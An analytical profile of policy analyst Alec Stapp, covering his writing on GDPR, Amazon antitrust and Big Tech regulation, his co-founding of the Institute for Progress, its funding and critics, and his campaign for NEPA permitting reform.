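# Alec Stapp: from technology policy analyst to head of the Institute for Progress

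## How did Alec Stapp become a technology policy analyst, and what did he argue?

Alec Stapp is an American policy analyst who heads the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank that he and Caleb Watney launched in January 2022. Before that he worked at four other research organisations and wrote mostly about competition law, data privacy and the largest technology companies.

A think tank researches public policy and tries to persuade officials and the public to act on its findings. It cannot pass laws or issue regulations, so it tries to influence policy through reports, newspaper articles, press statements and direct contact with lawmakers and their staff. For example, the Progressive Policy Institute (PPI), where Stapp used to work, runs a fellowship programme that places policy specialists with two groups of centrist Democrats in the House of Representatives, according to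 its staff biography *Stuart Malec*. In August 2026 PPI appointed a senior fellow for AI policy to work in the office of Don Beyer, a Virginia congressman, as O’Keefe (2026) reported in *PPI Names Astri Kimball Van Dyke Senior Fellow for Artificial Intelligence Policy*.

Stapp began with a student fellowship and had become a director by 2020. Job titles in policy research are used loosely, but a fellow is usually a researcher who writes under his or her own name, while a director runs an area of work and speaks for the organisation on it.

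### Education and early posts

*Alec Stapp*, a staff biography from the International Center for Law and Economics (ICLE), gives the fullest outline of his early career. He earned a bachelor's degree in economics at the University of Arizona and worked in operations at a Phoenix startup. He then studied for a master's in economics at George Mason University in Virginia, where he held a fellowship for master's students at the university's Mercatus Center. After that, he was a technology policy fellow at the Niskanen Center in Washington. He joined ICLE as a research fellow in March 2019, then moved to PPI as director of technology policy. Watney also worked at PPI, as director of innovation policy, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Caleb Watney*.

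Only the March 2019 step has a published date, and the others can only be dated approximately. The Niskanen fellowship ended before then. It probably covered June 2018, when Stapp published an article with Ryan Hagemann, whom HuffPost's *Ryan Hagemann* lists as Niskanen's technology and civil liberties analyst. No source gives the year of Stapp's master's degree. He was still completing it according to *Alec Stapp*, a biography from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that hosted him on a panel in July 2019. He had it by the time ProMarket, a University of Chicago website about competition policy, put up its author page *Alec Stapp* during his PPI years. He was therefore working as an analyst before he finished the degree. He was still writing with ICLE colleagues in September 2019, and the earliest dated PPI document with his title is from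 6 October 2020.

Mercatus is a free-market research centre. Niskanen began as a libertarian group and was moving towards the political centre around the time Stapp worked there. Geoffrey Manne founded ICLE in 2009 after working in Microsoft's legal department. It applies economics to law and is generally sceptical of new regulation. The NYU Review of Law & Social Change's *Geoffrey A. Manne* calls it nonpartisan. PPI belongs to the centrist wing of the Democratic Party.

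Those employers ranged from the libertarian right to the moderate left, but Stapp's articles give little sign of a political conversion. At ICLE in 2019, he argued against stretching antitrust law to reach Amazon, and at PPI in 2020 and 2021, he argued against new antitrust measures aimed at large technology companies in general. In the PPI articles, he also called for tougher enforcement in food and health care, though it is unclear whether he already held that view at ICLE. His jobs alone do not establish a party allegiance.

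### The costs of the GDPR

His first subject was privacy. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect on 25 May 2018. It gives people rights over the data companies hold on them, including the right to see it, have it deleted and move it to another service. A month later, Hagemann and Stapp (2018) called the law's aims laudable but blamed it for "a trail of not-so-creative destruction".

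Stapp returned to the subject on the law's first anniversary with *GDPR After One Year*, a post for ICLE's blog, Truth on the Market. He called it a "mix of data and anecdotes", and it mostly compiles other people's figures and quotations under headings that state the argument. He claimed that compliance costs had been "astronomical", that the new rights had backfired, and that the law had helped large companies against small ones and reduced investment in European startups.

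The evidence for these claims varies a good deal in quality. Stapp cited incidents to support his claim that data rights can backfire. Amazon had answered one customer's data request with 1,700 voice recordings belonging to someone else, and a hacker who broke into a Spotify account had used the right of access to request the owner's whole listening history. These incidents show that such failures are possible, but not how common they are.

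The largest number in the post is $150 billion, the possible compliance bill for American firms with more than 500 employees. Stapp took it from a *Fortune* article by Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin, which relied on a survey of 200 such firms by the consultancy PwC. In that survey, 68 percent planned to spend between $1 million and $10 million, and another 9 percent planned to spend more. The United States has over 19,000 firms of that size. The total comes near $150 billion only if every firm in the first group spends the full $10 million. If they spend $1 million each, and the 9 percent still spend $10 million, the total is about $30 billion. The survey covered planned spending, and actual spending may have been higher. The Mercatus Center's review of the law's first year cited PwC figures in which more than 40 percent of companies had spent over $10 million. "Astronomical" may therefore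 be fair, but the $150 billion is close to a worst case for the firms in the $1 million to $10 million range.

The investment claim is better supported. Stapp cited a working paper by Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman, who estimated that after the rollout weekly venture capital deals in the EU fell by 17.6 percent and the average amount raised per deal fell by 39.6 percent. Together, those declines would cut total investment by about half, which matches his statement that it fell "by as much as 50 percent". The same economists put possible job losses at between 3,604 and 29,819, which is a rough estimate.

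Stapp's evidence on competition came from Ghostery, which makes software that blocks web trackers. After May 2018, Google's trackers appeared on slightly more websites, Facebook's on 7 percent fewer, and those of the smallest companies on 32 percent fewer. The post ends with a "GDPR graveyard", a partial list of some two dozen services and products that had closed or left the EU. Stapp presented it as proof that small and medium-sized businesses had left "in droves". A list this short is weak evidence for that claim, and it includes the large retailer Williams-Sonoma.

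Stapp reported that Vienna would remove 220,000 name tags from its public housing for fear of fines. Wolfie Christl, a privacy researcher, pointed out on Twitter that the city had reversed the order after removing only 11,000, and Stapp added the correction to the post.

The more serious objection is that the post lists many costs but includes almost nothing on whether Europeans gained any privacy, which was the purpose of the law. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Unintended Consequences of GDPR* (2020), a commentary otherwise critical of the law, reported that the EU's own review after two years concluded that the regulation had strengthened individual rights. Ghostery, whose data Stapp relied on, also credited the GDPR with advancing citizens' rights online, though it found that the law may have harmed competition in advertising.

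Later research has supported his argument about market power. Peukert, Bechtold and Batikas followed more than 110,000 websites for 18 months and found that most suppliers of web technology lost market share after the GDPR while Google gained. They also found that websites reduced their connections to outside suppliers, especially those involving personal data, which privacy advocates can count as the law working even if economists count it as lost business. Yun (2024) reviewed 31 studies in *A Report Card on the Impact of Europe’s Privacy Regulation* and found a modest improvement in data protection, along with less startup activity, less innovation and more concentrated markets.

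Critics of regulation welcomed the post. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, quoted it at length shortly after it appeared.

### Amazon and predatory pricing

In May 2019, the month of the GDPR anniversary, Stapp joined a debate about Amazon that was reshaping American antitrust law, the body of law against monopolies and cartels. Amazon was accused of predatory pricing, which means selling below cost until rivals give up, then using the resulting market power to recover the losses. American courts require a plaintiff to show that this recovery, called "recoupment", is feasible. To judge whether a price is below cost, they usually compare it with average variable cost, which is the total of the costs that rise and fall with output, such as wholesale purchases and packaging, divided by the number of units.

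Lina Khan, then a law student and later chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), argued in 2017 that Amazon chose to price below cost to expand, and that patient investors made this possible. She proposed dropping the recoupment requirement for dominant platforms. Stout and Stapp (2019), in *Is Amazon Guilty of Predatory Pricing?*, asked how Amazon could have funded such losses. They wrote that investors were an unlikely source because Amazon had raised no equity since 2003 and had generated positive operating cash flow since 2002. It was also not obvious that profits from Amazon Web Services, the cloud computing division, subsidized the retail business. They cited a year in which North American retail earned $2.84 billion in operating income, compared with $4.33 billion for the cloud division.

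These figures cover whole divisions, but Khan's best example was a single product. Amazon had cut the price of nappies while competing with Diapers.com, then bought the site's owner, Quidsi, for $545 million. Stout and Stapp answered that shops routinely sell nappies at a loss to attract parents; the founders of Diapers.com had said in 2012 that they too lost money on every box. Later events also seemed inconsistent with a monopoly. Amazon closed Quidsi in 2017, and Quidsi's founders started another retailer, Jet.com, which Walmart bought for $3.3 billion. If new competitors can enter that easily, a company that cuts prices to drive out rivals cannot raise them again for long enough to recover its losses.

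A year later the House Judiciary Committee published internal Amazon emails that weakened the innocent reading of this story. RetailWire's *Emails detail how Amazon took down and acquired diapers.com parent* (2020) described the campaign they revealed to cut prices and press a threatening rival to sell. The emails bear on Amazon's intent but don't refute the recoupment argument. ITIF's *The Flawed Analysis Underlying Calls for Antitrust Reform* (2023) later supported Stapp on that point, faulting Khan for overlooking how easily parents switch between online and physical shops and how easily new sellers enter.

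The second target of the May 2019 post was Shaoul Sussman, a law student at Fordham University, who had proposed a way around the recoupment problem. He argued on ProMarket that a predatory firm never has to raise its prices. It can sell below its current costs, take the market, and profit later when its costs fall below the same price. His example was a ride-hailing company that sets fares as if it already had driverless cars. Sussman called Amazon only a prime suspect, citing its 2017 cash flow, which he put at minus $1.461 billion after payments on long-term equipment leases.

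Stout and Stapp made two good objections to the accounting. Leases are a fixed cost, so they do not belong in a test based on variable cost, and Amazon's leases mostly paid for cloud computing equipment, which has little to do with the price of goods in its shop. Their objection to the theory was more fundamental. They said that charging less now in the expectation of lower costs later is investment, and that a court that punished it would discourage companies from becoming more efficient. This is the main disagreement between the two sides. Sussman would presumably say that the harm lies in the profits a company earns once its competitors have gone. Stout and Stapp thought new competitors would arrive and bid those profits away. That is plausible in retail, but they offered little evidence for the prediction beyond Jet.com. They also conceded that cash flow can neither prove nor disprove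 predatory pricing.

Sussman extended his case in a second article, which did not mention Stapp. He argued that Amazon was already recouping through fees on the independent sellers on its marketplace. If a product was cheaper on another website, Amazon would remove the seller's "buy now" button. Sellers therefore pressed brands to raise the minimum price that any shop could advertise, and prices rose everywhere. Much of this was based on anonymous interviews and the accounts of one seller, whose product's price had risen by more than 30 percent in four years.

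On 13 September 2019, Manne, Stout and Stapp (2019) criticized that evidence in *The Real Story about Amazon, Counterfeit Listings, and Minimum Advertised Price*. They wrote that one product proves nothing about retail prices, and that Sussman had conflated the legal resale of genuine goods with the sale of counterfeits. Both points are fair. But they did not address the missing "buy now" button, which was central to his argument, and better evidence for that argument already existed. Five weeks earlier, Soper (2019) had reported in *Amazon Penalizes Marketplace Sellers That Offer Better Prices on Walmart.com* that Amazon's constant checks on rival prices were leading merchants to charge more on competing sites. Two legal scholars, Van Loo and Aggarwal, have since disputed the common assumption that Amazon's prices are low in *Amazon's Pricing Paradox*, though they take no side on whether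 it priced predatorily.

### The House report on digital markets

By October 2020, Stapp was at the Progressive Policy Institute (PPI). That month, the House antitrust subcommittee published a 450-page report on digital markets after an investigation of more than a year. Its recommendations included barring technology companies from both owning a platform and selling their own products on it. In the *PPI Statement on Digital Markets Report from House Subcommittee on Antitrust* (2020), issued the same day as the report, Stapp said the proposals would hinder innovative companies "simply because they are big". Fortune (2020) recommended his Twitter thread on the report's shortcomings but misnamed him "Alex Stapp".

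He made the full case in an article that ProMarket (2020) published on 28 October. His main evidence was that technology prices kept falling. Between December 1997 and September 2020, American consumer prices rose by 61 percent, while prices fell by 2 percent for books, 18 percent for music, and 86 percent for telephones, calculators and similar goods. From December 2009 to June 2020, prices fell by 35 percent for online display advertising and 62 percent for search and text advertising. Stapp accepted that technology companies had contributed to "devastating social problems", including the loss of privacy and interference in elections. He wanted targeted regulation for those problems because he did not think antitrust law could solve them.

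He argued that Congress should have looked at industries where prices were rising. Four companies produced 85 percent of American beef, and prosecutors had charged executives of several large chicken producers with price-fixing. Hospital prices had nearly tripled in 20 years, while prices overall had risen by about half. He also cited the standard index of market concentration, which adds up the squares of the companies' percentage shares, so that four equal companies score 2,500. In other industries, regulators routinely tried to block mergers that would push a market above 2,500, and the median American hospital market had reached 2,800 by 2013. A study of 246 hospitals that had changed owners found slightly worse patient experiences and no significant change in death rates, so better quality did not explain the higher prices. The remedies he listed included a 400 percent increase in the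 FTC staff who work on hospital mergers.

Falling prices are weaker evidence than they seem, because computing gets cheaper under almost any market structure. Stapp acknowledged in the article that prices might have fallen faster with more competition, and said that future court cases might show this. Edelman reported in *Wired* that the British competition authority estimated Google's share at 90 percent of the market for the software publishers use to sell advertising space, and 50 to 70 percent of the market for the tools advertisers use to buy it. A company with shares like those could keep much of the savings even as prices dropped. In a later case over Google's search engine, Judge Amit Mehta imposed remedies on the company, a decision that ProMarket's *Antitrust and Competition* discusses.

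Other critics rejected his choice between technology and everything else. The American Economic Liberties Project's *Why Congress Must Take on Big Tech Monopolies* (2020) called the House report "comprehensive, serious, and damning" and urged Congress to separate the platforms from their other businesses. The American Antitrust Institute, in an article with the National Farmers Union, agreed with Stapp about meat and used the same 85 percent figure for beef, but wanted action on both agriculture and technology. Stapp's article had partly answered such critics by arguing that the subcommittee's scarce time and staff should have gone first to the industries with the clearest harm to consumers. That would justify investigating those industries first, but not leaving the technology companies alone once someone has investigated them.

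He kept this position when the report led to legislation. When House members introduced a package of antitrust bills in June 2021, he called it "a devastating blow to American technological leadership" in the Progressive Policy Institute's *PPI Statement on New Antitrust Legislation* (2021). Eleven days later, in *PPI Statement on House Judiciary Committee Markup of Anti-Innovation Bills* (2021), he said again that economic concentration was a serious problem in many sectors and that these five bills failed to address it.

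### Who paid for the research

Both organisations that published this work took money from technology companies. A disclosure at the foot of Stapp's ProMarket article names Amazon, Facebook and Google among PPI's donors. All three were subjects of the House investigation he was criticising.

ICLE takes donations from individuals, foundations and businesses but does not publish their names, according to InfluenceWatch, a directory of advocacy groups. The Tech Transparency Project's *FTC Tech Hearings Stacked With Google-funded Speakers* describes the centre as Google-funded and says it has produced many papers defending Google from antitrust claims. The watchdog's survey of Google-funded research includes a paper that Manne co-wrote for ICLE. But Salon (2015) reported that an earlier ICLE paper on Google's search results carried a statement about the centre's funding. ICLE has made no known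 public reply to the watchdog's charge.

These allegations all concern ICLE's work on Google before Stapp arrived, and none mentions him. His own record there only partly fits the idea of a Google mouthpiece. He defended Amazon at length, but one of his main complaints about the GDPR was that it had strengthened Google against smaller competitors.

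## Why did Stapp and Caleb Watney found the Institute for Progress?

Stapp next founded the Institute for Progress with Caleb Watney. It takes no money from companies, and it first worked on science funding, immigration and pandemics rather than his earlier subjects, antitrust and privacy.

The new agenda was closer to the earlier work of his co-founder, Caleb Watney. Like Stapp, Watney earned a master's in economics at George Mason University and held a fellowship at the Mercatus Center. He then worked on technology policy at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, and later moved to PPI. According to his Federation of American Scientists biography, his work there included skilled immigration, basic science funding and emerging technologies such as AI.

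Stapp and Watney had already worked together in spring 2020, when Watney was still at R Street, on a paper about how to supply every American with a face mask. They wanted the government to let more kinds of company make masks and to promise to buy large quantities in advance, so that manufacturers would not fear a collapse in demand. Stapp said on the podcast Tech Refactored that they did not get the policy they wanted. He told the political writer Richard Hanania, in *Thinking about Influence in DC*, that they had talked for a couple of years about running their own organisation and decided to do it in the summer of 2021.

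### Progress studies and effective altruism

IFP grew out of two intellectual movements. The first, progress studies, was named in a July 2019 *Atlantic* article by Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason, and Patrick Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe. They defined progress as the economic, technological, scientific, cultural and organisational advances that have raised living standards over the past two centuries. They acknowledged that many scholars already studied parts of this but thought the research was too fragmented, according to the extract in Marginal Revolution's *We need a new science of progress* (2019). They wanted a field that would find out what causes progress and recommend ways to speed it up.

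Many academics were indignant. Coyle (2019), an economist, reported that they pointed to the large body of existing research, though she thought many crucial questions about economic progress remained unanswered. A reviewer in Lady Science's *Progress Studies and other Merry-Go-Rounds* found it circular to propose that studying progress would produce more of it. The best defence is that the proposal's aim was new. Cowen and Collison called their field "closer to medicine than biology", a phrase that the Psychology of Technology Institute's *On Progress* identifies as central to the proposal. Stapp used the same comparison in a July 2022 interview with the McKinsey Global Institute, and added that the field needed new institutions, such as think tanks, to put its ideas into practice.

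The second movement, effective altruism, asks how to do the most good with a given amount of time or money. The two overlap but differ in temperament. Jason Crawford, a leading writer on progress, said in an exchange with the editor Clara Collier that effective altruists worry about what could go wrong with new technology, while the progress community is excited about what could go right. In *The EA-Progress Studies War is Here, and It’s a Constructive Dialogue!*, Collier and Crawford agree that both camps put technology at the centre of human welfare. IFP combines the two concerns in its mission statement, promising to accelerate scientific, technological and industrial progress "while safeguarding humanity's future".

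### The launch essay

Stapp and Watney launched IFP on 20 January 2022 with an essay on its website, *Progress Is a Policy Choice* (2022). They wrote that American productivity growth had been in long-term decline since the 1970s, scientific discovery was slowing, and life expectancy had stalled for years and then dropped in the pandemic. They added that a subway extension in New York cost up to 15 times as much per kilometre as one elsewhere. Yet they thought inventors still had plenty of ideas, and listed mRNA vaccines, advanced geothermal energy and cheap rocket launches among the advances within reach.

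Stapp and Watney blamed government, rather than a lack of technology, for holding back progress. They wrote that over 50 years the United States had multiplied the "veto points" at which somebody can block a project, neglected the government's ability to carry out its own plans, and become more polarised.

Stapp and Watney wanted the government to remove rules that hold up private investment and to spend money in ways that encourage invention. It can pay for research directly or promise a reward for a result. An advance market commitment, for instance, is a promise to buy a product that nobody has made yet. The Trump administration did this with COVID vaccines in Operation Warp Speed, which Stapp and Watney regarded as a model.

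They proposed to start with three areas:

- **Metascience**, the study of how to fund and organise science better. Lead researchers reported spending 44 percent of their time on grant paperwork, and their average age at the National Institutes of Health had risen from 39 in 1980 to 51 in 2008. Stapp's favourite proposal in that year's interviews was a lottery among rejected grant applications. If the winners later produced research as good as the projects that reviewers had picked, the reviewing was not worth its cost.
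- **High-skilled immigration.** Immigrants made up 18 percent of the workforce but had won 38 percent of the country's Nobel Prizes in science. The founders wanted more green cards for science graduates and wider use of the O-1, a visa for people of "extraordinary ability" that has no annual cap.
- **Biosecurity**, meaning protection against pandemics. They called for monitoring of wastewater for new viruses and for spare capacity to make mRNA vaccines.

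In one of their examples, they asked why no new nuclear plant had opened since the Nuclear Regulatory Commission was created in 1975, but in fact dozens of reactors had. A few weeks later, Stapp correctly said that no plant that had applied to the commission for a construction permit had begun operating. That changed when two reactors at Plant Vogtle in Georgia started up in 2023 and 2024.

A bigger problem is that progress may be less a matter of choice than the title implies. In Noahpinion's *Alec Stapp and Caleb Watney of the Institute for Progress*, the economics writer Noah Smith asked what had caused the slowdown. Stapp named three causes, from the most to the least changeable: sclerotic institutions, an older and more cautious population, and the growing difficulty of finding good new ideas. By July he was telling the McKinsey Global Institute that he put the most weight on the difficulty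 of finding ideas. He worried that making institutions 10, 20 or even 30 percent better might not be enough. In that case, better policy would still be worth having, but it might not bring back the growth of the mid-twentieth century.

### How IFP was meant to differ

Stapp and Watney started a new think tank instead of trying to change an existing one. Stapp's reason was that older think tanks had spent decades defending their positions, and their leaders had little wish to reverse them just because a newcomer told them to.

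IFP looks for issues that are important, tractable (policy could realistically change now) and neglected (few others are working on them), a test borrowed from effective altruism. Pandemic prevention met these criteria easily. COVID had made politicians willing to listen, and Stapp, who managed the biosecurity team despite being new to the subject, felt he had already met everyone in Washington who worked on it. Housing was important but seemed too hard to take on first. Stapp told the podcaster Ben Yeoh in February 2022 that AI was not on the first list because the founders thought they had little to add and effective altruists were already investing heavily in it.

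Immigration fits the test least well, since hardly any subject in American politics gets more attention. Stapp argued that high-skilled immigration was nonetheless neglected. He said large technology companies had little reason to lobby for change because the main work visa, the H-1B, ties employees to the firm that sponsors them. That is plausible, but almost any issue will look neglected if it is defined narrowly enough.

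The second difference is how IFP judges its own work. IFP says on its *Team* page that it is "laser-focused on counterfactual policy impact", meaning changes that would not have happened without it. A think tank that campaigns for a bill already certain to pass has no such impact. Stapp thought the usual funding model encouraged the wrong things. Programme managers at foundations and companies need something to show their bosses, so think tanks promise them white papers and webinars a year ahead, whether or not anyone in Congress will need them by then. Most of IFP's donors don't tie their money to a project, so its staff can drop a paper and help with a bill instead.

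The drawback is that counterfactual impact is harder to measure than the number of papers. Stapp told Hanania that policy impact is "extremely hard to measure". Donors to IFP therefore have to take a good deal on trust. Watney was still arguing for this standard, and against project-based funding, in an April 2026 episode of ChinaTalk.

Stapp described IFP as an "internet first" and even "Twitter first" think tank. By his figures, only about a tenth of Americans used Twitter regularly, but that tenth included the journalists and congressional staff who shape policy. Older think tanks employ separate teams for research, publicity and contact with officials. IFP wanted a few well-paid people who could do all three, on the theory that whoever writes a proposal is the best person to promote it. In February 2022 it had four staff and a shared office.

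The institute made up for its small size by working with others. Within days of its launch, the Federation of American Scientists' *Progress Studies Policy Accelerator* (2022) announced a joint seven-week programme in which 18 contributors wrote policy memos.

### "Secret Congress"

The founders took their theory of how laws pass from Simon Bazelon and Matthew Yglesias, who wrote about "Secret Congress" in 2021. According to this theory, bills pass more easily when they get little publicity. Once one party adopts a cause, the other party's supporters turn against it and see compromises that were recently possible as betrayals.

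Watney told Smith that an idea still needs some attention. Congressional staff must believe it is acceptable within their party and worth including in a crowded bill, and many look for those signals on Twitter. He said an idea in the "sweet spot" is popular with influential writers online but never mentioned by Tucker Carlson or Rachel Maddow, then the best-known partisan hosts on cable television.

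Congress packs many unrelated measures into a few large bills that it has to pass each year, and overworked staff write the text. A think tank can offer those staff expertise and drafting help towards goals they already have. Watney expected to win only "a few small tweaks" this way, but small changes can be worth a lot in a government that had spent $6.8 trillion the previous year.

The evidence for the theory is mixed. The launch essay cites a ban on surprise medical bills, a higher age for buying tobacco and $35 billion for clean energy research, all passed under President Trump with little fuss. But it also cites $5.3 trillion in COVID relief, which was front-page news for a year, and the last of those relief bills passed with no Republican votes. It's also hard to tell cause from effect, since a bill that nobody strongly opposes tends both to pass and to stay out of the news. Stapp gave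 Hanania somewhat better evidence, mentioning research that found presidential speeches made bills less likely to pass.

Hanania also asked whether the theory conflicted with democracy. Stapp called that "a fair tension" and replied that demagogues distort public debate, and that most Americans would support his proposals if someone explained them. His example was a plan to spend $6 billion a year for ten years on preventing pandemics. Economists had estimated COVID's cost to the United States at $16 trillion, so the plan would pay for itself if it cut the chance of one more such pandemic by less than half a percentage point. This argument supports the spending more strongly than it supports keeping quiet about it.

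Some of IFP's allies doubt that quiet work is enough. At a 2024 conference that IFP co-hosted, the journalist Derek Thompson argued that reforming decades of regulation would take a mass movement, while Yglesias warned that a movement could spoil what had made the experts effective. Alex Trembath describes the dispute in the Breakthrough Institute's *Progressives Against Abundance?*

### Funders and critics

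IFP's largest known early backer was Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a funder with close ties to effective altruism. Its grant page, *Institute for Progress*, records a grant of $2,215,000 over a year and a half, awarded in October 2021, three months before the launch. The EA Forum's *Institute for Progress* lists the other backers as of July 2022: Patrick Collison and his brother John; Emergent Ventures, a grant programme that Cowen runs at Mercatus; Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed that November; and the FTX Future Fund, which gave $480,000. Patrick Collison and Cowen, who had named progress studies, thus both helped fund its think tank.

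In 2023 Open Philanthropy added three grants totaling $9,341,660 over three years, roughly doubling its annual support from about $1.5 million to $3.1 million. Later funders include the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, Arnold Ventures and the Smith Richardson Foundation. IFP accepts no money from corporations or foreign governments.

Dylan Gyauch-Lewis of the Revolving Door Project, a progressive watchdog, argued in The American Prospect in November 2024 that IFP nonetheless has "a bevy of corporate ties". She was criticizing the wider "abundance" movement, which wants more housing, energy and technology, as neoliberalism under a new name. She noted that Peter Thiel, the right-wing technology investor, had paid to launch Emergent Ventures, and that the Koch network of conservative donors backs Mercatus. IFP had also received $110,000 in 2022 from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think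 tank whose executive director sits on IFP's board.

None of this breaks IFP's rule, which applies to companies but not to the people who grew rich from them. The $110,000 was also only about a twentieth of Open Philanthropy's first grant. She also called IFP "extremely pro-crypto", but her evidence was one suggestion by each founder, and cryptocurrency was not among IFP's policy areas.

Stapp had responded to a similar charge in 2022, when Smith asked how he would answer people on the left who saw IFP as a front for rich technology owners. He said that IFP took no corporate money and named its donors on its website, and that anyone who wanted to get rich would not work at a think tank. He also said that new technologies would need "strong public involvement" in their financing and oversight. Trembath, whose organisation belongs to the same movement, replied directly to Gyauch-Lewis that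 she had found non-profits taking money from large philanthropies, which progressive groups do too.

She made a stronger argument against the movement's ideas, that regulations protect people as well as delay projects, and that a Congress this divided may never restore the ones it repeals. Stapp partly agrees. He told Yeoh that Robert Moses, who built much of modern New York, had driven roads and bridges through black and brown neighbourhoods without asking the residents, and that the country had since overcorrected and needed a middle ground. But the five ambitious reforms he listed on Tech Refactored included repealing the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires environmental reviews of major federal projects, and repeal would go well past a middle ground. His fallback was to add more exemptions.

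The rule against corporate money also doesn't prevent IFP from depending on a single foundation. Open Philanthropy made its first grant to IFP for work on policies relevant to Open Philanthropy's own programmes, and it already funded work on all three of IFP's opening subjects. This overlap may only mean that the two groups used the same test and reached the same answers. Still, a think tank with one dominant funder would risk losing funding if it disagreed with that funder. The two organisations have also grown closer since then, with Watney going to work for Coefficient Giving in 2026.

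## What has Stapp worked on at the institute, and what is his role now?

Stapp is now IFP's sole chief executive, and Tim Fist, who previously directed its emerging technology policy, is president. Stapp and Watney were co-CEOs until mid-2026. Watney had left by 9 July 2026, when Coefficient Giving published *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026). Watney now oversees the funder's work on American AI policy, its Abundance & Growth Fund and its relations with government. It is unclear exactly when Stapp's title changed, and his author page at IFP still listed him as co-CEO in August.

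The two founders had divided the work by subject. Watney managed the teams for metascience, high-skilled immigration and emerging technology, which includes AI, according to his staff biography at Coefficient Giving. IFP's team page lists two other areas, biotechnology and infrastructure. Stapp managed biosecurity from the start, and he probably managed infrastructure too, since Watney's biography doesn't include it among his teams.

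Stapp's own writing fits this division. IFP lists twelve publications under his name from January 2022 to November 2024. Five are about infrastructure and four, including the most recent, are about biotechnology. The other three are the institute's launch essay, a case for high-skilled immigration, and an article calling SpaceX an underrated national asset. The list then has no entries for almost two years, while IFP's specialists were publishing several reports a month. In November 2026, Stapp published an essay on permitting, timed for a vote in Congress.

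### The case against environmental review

Stapp has returned to permitting more often than any other subject, and his main target is the 1970 National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA). The law applies whenever a federal agency builds, funds or must approve a project, including many private ones, such as a solar farm on federal land. The agency must study the likely environmental effects before it decides. Routine projects are exempt from detailed study, and many others need only a short assessment. A project likely to have significant effects needs an environmental impact statement, which the agency publishes in draft and revises after public comment.

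Under NEPA, an agency can approve a harmful project as long as it considers the harm and discloses it. Opponents who think the agency did either badly can sue.

Stapp's argument depends on the difference between procedural rules and direct limits on pollution. In *It's now or never for permitting reform in Congress*, a guest essay for Noahpinion, he wrote that the substantive protections in laws like the Clean Air Act had brought enormous benefits relative to their costs, but that procedural rules had brought few (Stapp, 2026). Under NEPA, if an agency's review leaves out a possible effect or a way of reducing it, opponents can challenge the review in court. A judge can then halt the project or cancel its permits and send it back for further review, which opponents can also challenge. IFP calls this the "litigation doom loop". Developers who expect it raise their cost estimates and consider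 fewer projects.

He had been making the environmental version of this case since September 2022, when he published *How to Stop Environmental Review from Harming the Environment*. The idea is that a country can only cut its emissions by building a lot, including solar farms, wind farms and power lines, so a law that slows all construction protects the existing, more polluting energy system. In April 2024, in *Moving Past Environmental Proceduralism*, he asked what the activists of fifty years ago might have done differently with today's knowledge. The 2026 essay suggests that they should have kept the pollution limits and relied much less on procedure.

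In his best statistic, Stapp wrote that 64 percent of the solar projects that needed an impact statement between 2010 and 2018 faced a lawsuit and 32 percent were cancelled, both higher rates than for fossil fuel projects. Those rates are striking for a law meant to help the environment, but they cover only projects that needed a full statement, and most solar farms don't. They also don't separate developers who gave up because of a lawsuit from those who gave up because of money, land or a missing grid connection.

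The evidence that reviews have become slower is also suggestive. *Letter of Support for Permitting Reform* (Hochman, 2025), a coalition letter to congressional leaders, gives an average of 2.2 years for highway project reviews in the 1970s and almost four years for impact statements today. The comparison is loose because the earlier figure covers only highways, while the current one covers projects of every kind.

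Stapp's essay also names the National Historic Preservation Act. His colleagues examined 96 federal energy reviews under Section 106 of that act, which requires agencies to consider damage to historic places (IFP, 2026). Clean energy and transmission projects had review areas about ten times larger than those of fossil fuel projects, and reviewers were more than eight times as likely to find an "adverse effect". Some of this gap arises because wind turbines are tall and power lines run for many miles, so people can see them from more places. IFP argues that a distant view of a wind farm usually does little harm. IFP (2026) reported in June that Ben Schifman and Aidan Mackenzie, who work on infrastructure there, had proposed limits on studies of visual impact and a legal deadline for each step.

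Defenders of environmental review can answer that its benefits are hard to count. An agency that expects a lawsuit may move a road away from a wetland before anybody sues, and that improvement won't appear in litigation figures. Stapp's claim that the procedures bring few benefits is therefore much harder to prove than his claim that they cause delay. His example of Robert Moses's roads also shows why Americans wanted such procedures.

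The Supreme Court had also dealt with part of the problem before Congress did. In May 2025, in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, it told judges to defer to agencies on what a review should cover, and said that a project need not lose its approval because its review was flawed. Stapp's description of judges halting projects over an omission is more accurate for the years before that ruling than for the months after it.

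### From a "grand bargain" to a law

Congress had tried several times to change the system. A bill failed in 2022. In June 2023 a deal to raise the federal debt limit included modest changes to NEPA, which Stapp described to The Dispatch as "just the lowest-hanging fruit". That September he published *A Grand Bargain for Permitting Reform*, arguing that the two parties could transform American energy production if they reached a deal. Another ambitious bill failed in 2024.

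The deal came with the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA), which Trump signed on 3 December 2026. CBS News' *Trump signs sweeping bipartisan permitting reform bill aimed at boosting energy projects* (2026) described it as the biggest overhaul in decades of the process for federal energy and infrastructure projects. The act gives every kind of developer protection from lawsuits, including companies that drill for gas or lay pipelines. In exchange, supporters of clean energy get a federal "backstop" power over transmission lines, which lets the national government approve a line's route and permits if the usual process fails to. New solar and geothermal plants need those lines to reach customers.

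The law targets the doom loop. According to Joule Post's *BAAJA Permitting Reform Becomes Law and Cuts NEPA Lawsuits to 150 Days* (2026), it cuts the time opponents have to challenge a review from up to six years to 150 days. Only those who took part in the public comment period may sue. A court that finds a flaw can send the review back to the agency for correction, but it can no longer cancel the approval and stop construction in the meantime.

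The new law does less than Stapp once wanted. In 2022 he included repealing NEPA in a list of ambitious reforms, whereas this law keeps the duty to review and weakens the penalty for doing it badly. Stapp wrote that the bill would maintain every substantive environmental protection that exists today. That is fair as far as pollution limits go, but for people who live near a project, the power to stop it in court may matter more than any of those limits.

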